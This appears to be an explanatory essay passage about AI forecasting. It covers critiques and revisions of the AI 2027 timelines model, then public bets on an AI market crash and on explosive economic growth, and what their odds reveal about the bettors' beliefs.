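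A reader of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* on LessWrong questioned the team's account of planning skill as a loop of dividing up a problem, trying a part and trying again on failure. The reader thought this would also describe bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. Long tasks might need abilities that the loop leaves out and current AI lacks, in which case the curve could stall before it turns upwards.

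Lifland used his intuition to estimate how much harder it is to go from 1-hour to 4-hour tasks than from 1-week to 4-week tasks, and so on, without first working out what his answers would imply for the model. They implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last at the shorter lengths and 30% less at the longer ones. The original 10% was therefore too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. He couldn't find a better curve that was equally simple, so he kept the original one and changed the reduction to 8%. It's hard to see how argument could settle this, since the evidence is one programmer's sense of how hard various projects feel.

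The AI Futures Project answered Johnson's test more convincingly. It argued that if the horizon really were 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling should take much longer than 4.5 months, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. The doubling time should still be 4.5 months when the horizon passes 15 minutes. By that rule, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The test had exposed a hidden assumption in the code, that the doubling time had to match the starting horizon, but it had not shown that the curve was wrong from 15 minutes onwards.

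The same curve also fits the past surprisingly well. Extended backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025, it reaches 2 seconds in mid-2019, and METR's figure for GPT-3, which came out in 2020, is also 2 seconds. The AI Futures Project admitted that the fit was largely luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. Checking it would have exposed the bug.

A footnote in the response also contains an error. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 26 minutes. The team calculated that this implied a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about four months counting from 1 April, when the team says it published its model. For the second figure it used a gap of 3.2 months, but the correct gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months. The team did not base its update mainly on this evidence,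 but the error makes the early data look more favourable to the original forecast.

### "Only the price"

Mowshowitz called the critique excellent in substance but disliked its presentation, including the word "bad" in its title. He agreed that Johnson's test showed something was wrong, and suggested that the superexponential effects should begin only once the horizon is at least minutes long. He was less troubled by the equation producing nonsense after 45 months, since a model of runaway progress can be expected to break down once progress becomes extremely fast. He also thought the forecasters had understated their uncertainty in both directions.

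Mowshowitz concluded that none of the criticisms challenged the fundamental findings, "only the price", meaning the dates and probabilities. This is fair to the scenario, because its sequence of events could happen two years late. But the timelines model existed only to estimate those dates and probabilities. He himself said that 2028 is very different from 2029, and his own median was substantially later than 2027.

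The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as support for his view that people who warn about AI should submit their work to peer review. Mowshowitz replied that titotal's critique was peer review. The critique came out two months after AI 2027, and one of Mowshowitz's readers objected that most people who will ever read AI 2027 had already done so by then, whereas journals review papers before publication.

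titotal's strongest complaint was about people who made life decisions on the basis of the model. A physicist would want a model to have a solid theoretical basis or a record of matching the data before relying on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. Lifland replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school will regret the cost if AGI arrives before they graduate, and ignoring the possibility amounts to assuming that it is far away. Both sides recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. They differed on whether a flawed model helps people to make such plans or just makes them overconfident.

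Another critic, who got much less attention, wrote an EA Forum post accusing AI 2027 of repeatedly misrepresenting its sources, and gave one example. The scenario says that self-improvement for general intelligence had already seen minor successes, and links to a paper on training AI by breaking hard problems into easier ones. The paper reports tests of the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and leaves a convincing real-world demonstration to future work.

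The complaint has some merit, because the paper is weak support for a statement about general intelligence. This kind of mistake also suits a $100 bounty, since anyone can compare the sentence with the paper. One reader replied that the authors had probably just been clumsy, and that titotal's critique seemed much more concerning. Nobody from the AI 2027 team replied there, and the AI Futures Project mentions only titotal and Johnson when describing its payments for criticism of the model.

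### Five years later

At the end of December 2025, the team replaced the old model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model has no RE-Bench step, starts its simulation in 2012 so that anyone can compare it with the past, and lets website visitors change the inputs. It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027, on the old superexponential curve, to December 2031. The team broke down this delay as follows.

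| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this came directly from new measurements, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to better modelling. The largest part of the change had two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even as new ideas became harder to find. The team said it had not realised it was assuming this. Second, the old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. The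 bug titotal found accounted for about half of that overestimate.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining delay came from critics. Johnson complained in spring 2025 that the model left out the chips that experiments need. The new model includes them, which pushes its forecast back by about a year, but the team does not say whether he prompted the change. The AI Futures Project says that titotal's feedback influenced its later modelling in less direct ways, and that it started paying more attention to whether its models fit the past.

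The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve that titotal had attacked. Kokotajlo reported in the project's announcement that replacing it with a plain exponential would delay his date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that the faster doubling time of recent years would continue, the date was 2030. A physicist who commented on the project's blog still called superexponential trends "unphysical". In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland discussed when time horizons go infinite.

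Both forecasters used their judgement to adjust the new model's results. Lifland moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He was glad to have made a similar allowance the first time. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range. He said he still leaned intuitively towards something close to the AI 2027 story, but a year or two later.

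Kokotajlo also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast within three months and expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who expects to move a forecast in a particular direction should do so immediately, by the same rule that limited how often Beckstead could expect to pay his largest prize. Kokotajlo may have preferred to wait until he could explain the change in public.

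### And back again

Between December and the first quarterly update of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation about a year earlier, and Lifland moved his two years earlier. In December, Kokotajlo had named some of the evidence that would persuade him to expect AI sooner, including time horizons continuing to grow at their recent pace and AI companies' revenue at least quadrupling in 2026.

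The team's grading of AI 2027 against events led to a similar conclusion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the team's first estimate for 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028. At the revised estimate of 75%, it would arrive in autumn 2027. These dates assume a constant ratio, but the scenario has progress accelerating sharply in 2027, so a small early delay could grow or shrink.

The team's November 2026 forecast for 2027 was about an AI that could replace a company's researchers, not the superhuman coder. But if that forecast is right, the coder will probably arrive by about then too. The original model's median of August 2027 would then be more accurate than the corrected median of November 2029, and much more accurate than the new model's December 2031.

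The bug would still be a mistake even if fixing it made the forecast less accurate. If one mistake makes a forecast nine months too early and another makes it twelve months too late, the forecast is off by only three months, and fixing only the first makes it off by twelve. titotal found an error that made the model's dates too early, but faster progress in 2026 suggests that other assumptions were making them too late. A prize for improving the forecast's accuracy might therefore have paid titotal nothing.

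## Bets on the AI economy, and what odds reveal about belief

AI 2027 and the models behind it mainly forecast what AI companies would build. Other people have bet on how AI will affect revenues, jobs and economic growth, and company accounts and official statistics can settle those bets. It is harder to tell what these bettors believe, because the event they are betting on may change how much their winnings are worth.

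### The crash that did not come

In spring 2025 an AI critic who writes as Remmelt offered to bet that the AI market would crash within a year. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (2025) admitted that a crash was hard to define. He wondered whether a 40% drop in venture capital investment or a 30% drop in chatbot subscriptions would count.

Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, settled on revenue. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, would pay Remmelt $25,000 if at least two of these three things happened, and otherwise Remmelt would pay him $5,000:

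- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

None of them came close. CNBC put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, about eight times the threshold. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already $1 billion in January 2025 and had grown to $14 billion by February 2026. Nvidia's data centre revenue also stayed far above $8.5 billion a quarter.

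Remmelt had in effect lost by the end of February 2026. By then both AI companies had almost certainly earned enough to pass their full-year thresholds, so at most one of the three conditions could still come true. Abramovitch asked Remmelt for payment early in 2026 and offered to make a similar bet. Neither has confirmed in their public discussion of the bet that Remmelt paid.

The result is weak evidence about the crash Remmelt expected. He thought one was likely by 2029, and that it would mostly hit investment while customers kept paying for their subscriptions. A reader, Emre Kaplan, pointed out that such a crash would not meet the bet's criteria. The two men had discussed measures of investment but found faults in each. For example, Remmelt worried that Anthropic's executives would avoid selling shares at a lower price, like homeowners who refuse to sell during a downturn. He accepted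 the criteria as a compromise partly because he had asked for high odds.

The odds imply a 16.7% chance of a crash. When Remmelt agreed to the bet, he put his chance of winning at about a quarter, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. Eleven days later Remmelt lowered his estimate to about one in eight. This changed his expected result from a $2,500 gain to a $1,250 loss, but he kept his commitment. After he lowered his estimate, anyone who inferred from the odds that he thought a crash more than 16.7% likely would have been wrong.

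### Fifteen per cent in a year

A much larger bet followed in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill worked out most of the terms in public on X over two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets them out. MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, for a total of $60,000. On the other side, Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. MacAskill's side wins if America's real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier.

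Each of the detailed clauses closes off a way to win or lose by accident.

| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Growth counts from the previous peak | A recovery from a recession counting as a boom |
| Only humans count in "per person" | A boom disappearing because statisticians add AIs to the population |
| The first qualifying official figure settles the bet, but results between 14.5% and 15.5% wait for the third estimate | An early misreading deciding a close result, or later revisions reopening it |
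| Payments rise with consumer prices | Inflation wiping out the value of the stakes |

If output per person falls from 100 to 90 in a recession and reaches 104 a year later, it has grown almost 16% in that year but is only 4% above its old peak, so MacAskill's side would not win. The clause about the old peak therefore protects Moll's side. The population clause protects MacAskill's side, because if output per human doubled and the official statistics added one AI to the population for every human, the published figure would not change.

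Growth figures are often revised, and the revisions clause covers this. A revision in September 2026 raised American growth for the second quarter of that year from 1.5% to 2.2%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Those are annual rates, so the revision changed the level of output by less than 0.2%. The half-point margin on each side of 15% should be wide enough for revisions of that size.

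The bet consists of three separate bets between pairs of people. No third party holds the stakes, so the bettors rely on each other's reputations. If officials abandon the statistic or the two sides disagree about the result, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors have not chosen one yet.

*Roundup #88* (Smith, 2026) quotes Moll's announcement on 1 September that the economist Alex Imas had joined his side, that Albanie had raised his stake, and that the total was now $425,000. At the same odds, the additional $125,000 would be $25,000 from Albanie against $100,000 from Imas. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and Moll's side had gained Robin Hanson, who had proposed betting markets for science. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which takes these details from the economist Arnold Kling,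 reports that Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000.

Moll's side expects AI to become very capable. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and consider yearly growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6% would make them ten times as rich.

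Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth needs five things to happen together. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. The extra output needs buyers and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI must not cause destructive cyber incidents, and automated research has to make technology advance explosively. Odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20% chance that all five happen. If the five were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 72%. They are probably not independent, since AI that automates research is also more likely to automate other work, so the individual chances could be lower.

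### What a dollar is worth in a boom

The odds in the growth bet don't necessarily mean that MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen think a boom is more than 20% likely. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten assumed that odds and beliefs should match, saying that someone who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 should be willing to take 3 to 1 odds. But Gary Marcus had warned readers not to infer his beliefs from his odds against Brundage. In the growth bet, adjusting the payments for inflation keeps their purchasing power constant, but money may still matter less to a winner who has become rich.

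Let *m* be the worth of an extra dollar in the boom, compared with an extra dollar if there is no boom. Someone on the fast-growth side stakes $1 to win $4, and breaks even when

*p* × 4*m* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1 / (1 + 4*m*)

The examples in the table assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, which makes an extra dollar half as valuable to someone with twice the income.

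| *m* | Probability needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | The boom halves the bettor's income |
| 1 | 20% | The bettor is equally well off either way |
| 0.5 | 33% | The boom doubles the bettor's income |
| 0.25 | 50% | The boom makes the bettor four times as rich |

A low *m* has the opposite effect on Moll's side, because losing money in a boom hurts less. If *m* is 0.5 for everyone, a person who thinks a boom is 30% likely should bet against it at these odds. Two people who both put the chance at 33% would be indifferent between the two sides, and anyone who inferred from the odds that they put it at 20% would be wrong about both.

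New products might keep money valuable in a boom by giving rich people more to spend it on. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an EA Forum post, thinks that historically extra spending has still mattered less as people got richer, but that new products have made this effect weaker. That suggests an *m* below 1, though not necessarily far below. The bet pays out as soon as the figures show a 15% rise. If a bettor's income is only 15% higher by then, *m* is 0.87 and they need a 22% chance of winning instead of 20%. For *m* to be as low as 0.25, the bettor would have to gain much more than the average person, perhaps by owning shares in AI companies.

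Other people could lose out from a boom. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an "extreme" scenario in which yearly growth reaches 15% by 2030. In that scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and almost one in five people who do cognitive work are unemployed. Workers as a group would then earn less than before unless the economy had grown by more than a third. A bettor who expected to lose their job in the boom could sensibly bet on fast growth even while thinking its probability was well below 20%.

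MacAskill's *m* is especially hard to guess because he will not receive the winnings. If he wins, Moll's $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety and governance or on reducing existential risk. MacAskill may think such a charity could do far more good with the money during a boom than he could with $10,000 if there is no boom. Or he may think that by then the charity will be rich or its work will come too late.

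### Paying in shares

In 2023 Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett dealt with some of this in another growth bet by tying the stakes to the stock market. Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if gross world product rises at least 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Caplan would then owe him whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in July 2023 has become. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan the value of $500 invested the same way. Caplan explained that $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Barnett has a similar bet with Ted Sanders, with $4,000 in an index fund against $1,000. He also wins that bet if the world's energy consumption jumps by 30%.

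If a share is worth *s* times as much in a boom as it would be otherwise, Barnett needs a probability of

*p* = 1 / (1 + 4*ms*)

Suppose he is three times as rich in a boom, so that *m* is a third, but shares are also worth three times as much. Then *ms* is 1 and he again needs 20%. If shares do not rise at all, he needs 43%. The method works best if the stock market rises about as much as the bettor's own wealth.

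Shares cannot prevent every misunderstanding. In the same post, Caplan argued that regulation would stop world output from more than doubling in a year, but his bet with Barnett requires a rise of only 30%.

### Hedges, opponents and publicity

Some people bet to insure themselves against an outcome. Remmelt called his bet a hedge because he planned to use any winnings to pay someone to organise communities against AI companies while they were weak from a crash. If he thought a dollar would do 1.4 times as much good after a crash, the bet broke even for him at a one-in-eight chance of a crash, his lower estimate. Vasco Grilo's bet with David Manheim on unemployment could also work as insurance. In May 2025 Manheim agreed in principle to stake $1,000 against Grilo's $2,000 that American unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027, and Grilo published an announcement that September. Manheim's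 side of the bet breaks even at a 33% chance of that outcome, or at 20% for someone who expects a dollar to be worth twice as much to them during high unemployment. Readers don't have to guess what bettors believe if the bettors publish their probabilities and motives with the terms, as Remmelt and Abramovitch did.

Someone willing to take the other side of a bet may also know something the proposer doesn't. Suppose Ana thinks a boom is 30% likely and considers offering to bet on fast growth at 4 to 1. Suppose also that expert forecasters accept such offers half the time when no boom is coming, and a fifth of the time when one is. If an expert accepts, Ana should lower her estimate to about 15%, which is below the 20% she needs to break even. If she foresees this and doesn't offer the bet, that doesn't show she was lying about the 30%. Exchanging evidence before fixing the odds would help,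 and so would Tabarrok's blind trust, because it picks sides at random.

The risk of default is larger when the event that decides the bet also affects someone's ability to pay. A crash in AI shares could have hurt a trader like Abramovitch just when he owed $25,000. In his original offer, Remmelt asked for proof that the other side had the cash, or at least a good salary and savings. If there is a 10% chance that Ho or Moll does not pay, their opponents in the growth bet need about a 22% chance of winning to break even, up from 20%. Paying one side first, as in the extinction bets, only moves the risk to the other side.

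Holding the stakes in escrow as cash would remove this risk but make the growth bet unattractive. Suppose Ho had to keep his original $200,000 until early 2034 in an account that only matched inflation. If he could earn a real return of 5% a year elsewhere, he would give up about $87,000 in returns to win $50,000, so he would lose out even if he were certain there would be no boom. Putting shares in escrow instead would let the stakes keep growing.

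Publicity can easily matter more than a small stake. If MacAskill valued the attention at $5,000 whatever the outcome, he would need only a 10% chance of a boom to break even on his $10,000 stake. With a $100,000 stake, the same publicity would lower the break-even chance only from 20% to 19%. Abramovitch defended the size of his bet with Remmelt by saying that larger sums force people to be more serious. Another commenter, Jason, answered that stakes should be judged relative to the bettor's income, so a $5,000 bet can show more conviction from a student than from a banker. Bettors could state their stakes as a share of their savings, though few would want to. *Invitation for bets*, on the EA Forum, offers small bets for charity on an AI bubble and on slower revenue growth at Anthropic. Bets this small create a public record of disagreement but are weak evidence of conviction.

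The people who bet may be unusual in their field. Smith notes that most of those betting on fast growth are AI researchers and most of their opponents are economists, but Albanie and Imas both work at Google DeepMind. A survey is a better guide to what a profession thinks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was for substantial advances in AI by 2030 and yearly economic growth of only 2.5%.

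About 80% of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much as it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). However, the median could be 2.5% even if many respondents saw a 10% or 20% chance of a boom. To compare the survey with the bet, researchers would have to ask respondents for the probability of 15% growth by 2033.

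### Why the bets are still worth making

Betting forces people to be specific. To bet on economic growth, MacAskill and Moll agreed on a statistic, a threshold and a deadline, and closed two loopholes that a casual prediction would have left open. This took them only two days. Most people who predict explosive growth are far less specific. Moll and Imas list several examples, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s.

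Bets also make it harder to explain away a confident forecast. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, another EA Forum post, gives about 60% odds to growth "well above 10%, and maybe above 100%". A person who gave the growth bet's exact condition a 60% chance should accept 4 to 1 odds unless a dollar would be worth less than a sixth as much to them in the boom as without one. They could still have good reasons to refuse, such as having no savings, but they would have to state them. Opponents could then offer shares or smaller stakes, and someone who turned down every version would be less believable.

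Matthew Yglesias (2026) notes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Tyler Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as to buy Nvidia shares, and had paid off well. Unlike a bet, buying shares needs no opponent or arbiter, but it tests whether AI companies will make money, and somebody can be right about that and wrong about the danger.

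In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Alex Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, described the growth bet as a genuine disagreement and said he would side with Moll. He seems right that neither side was bluffing, since they were staking tens of thousands of dollars, but knowing that bettors are sincere is much less informative than knowing what probability they assign to the outcome.

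### How onlookers misread them

Taking MacAskill's side of the bet at 4 to 1 odds doesn't require expecting 15% growth, though Smith wrote that the people betting on fast growth were "forecasting *15% growth*". Someone who thought it 70% likely that growth would never reach 15% by the deadline could still reasonably take that side. MacAskill's side also wins if growth reaches 15% in just one year, whereas the survey's 2.5% is the annual growth rate in a typical forecast, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

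The size of the stakes also causes confusion. Moll's side originally put up four times as much money as MacAskill's because of the odds, not because it was four times as confident. Ho supplied two-thirds of the original $300,000. Without him, the bet would have been $10,000 against $40,000, with the same implied probability and the same arguments on each side.

The odds also don't show how strongly the sceptics disagree. Moll and Imas call yearly growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, which suggests a probability far below 20%. A reader of Bet On It raised the same problem about Caplan's bet against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, in which Karnofsky could win $5,000 and Caplan $1,000. The reader asked whether these stakes meant that Karnofsky put his chance of winning above one in six, or whether something else had determined them.

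People are most likely to misread the bet when it ends. Suppose MacAskill's side gives a boom a 30% chance and Moll's side gives it 2%. If there is no boom by 2034, a reader who had trusted both sides equally should favour Moll's by only 1.4 to 1, because both sides thought that outcome more likely. A boom should lead the same reader to favour MacAskill's by 15 to 1. A win for Moll would therefore be much weaker evidence than a win for MacAskill, but many people will probably treat it as proof that the economists were right all along.

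A clear result might not end the wider argument. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) says the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests this may be because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. If so, both sides could accept the official growth figures for 2033 and still disagree about what to expect in 2040.
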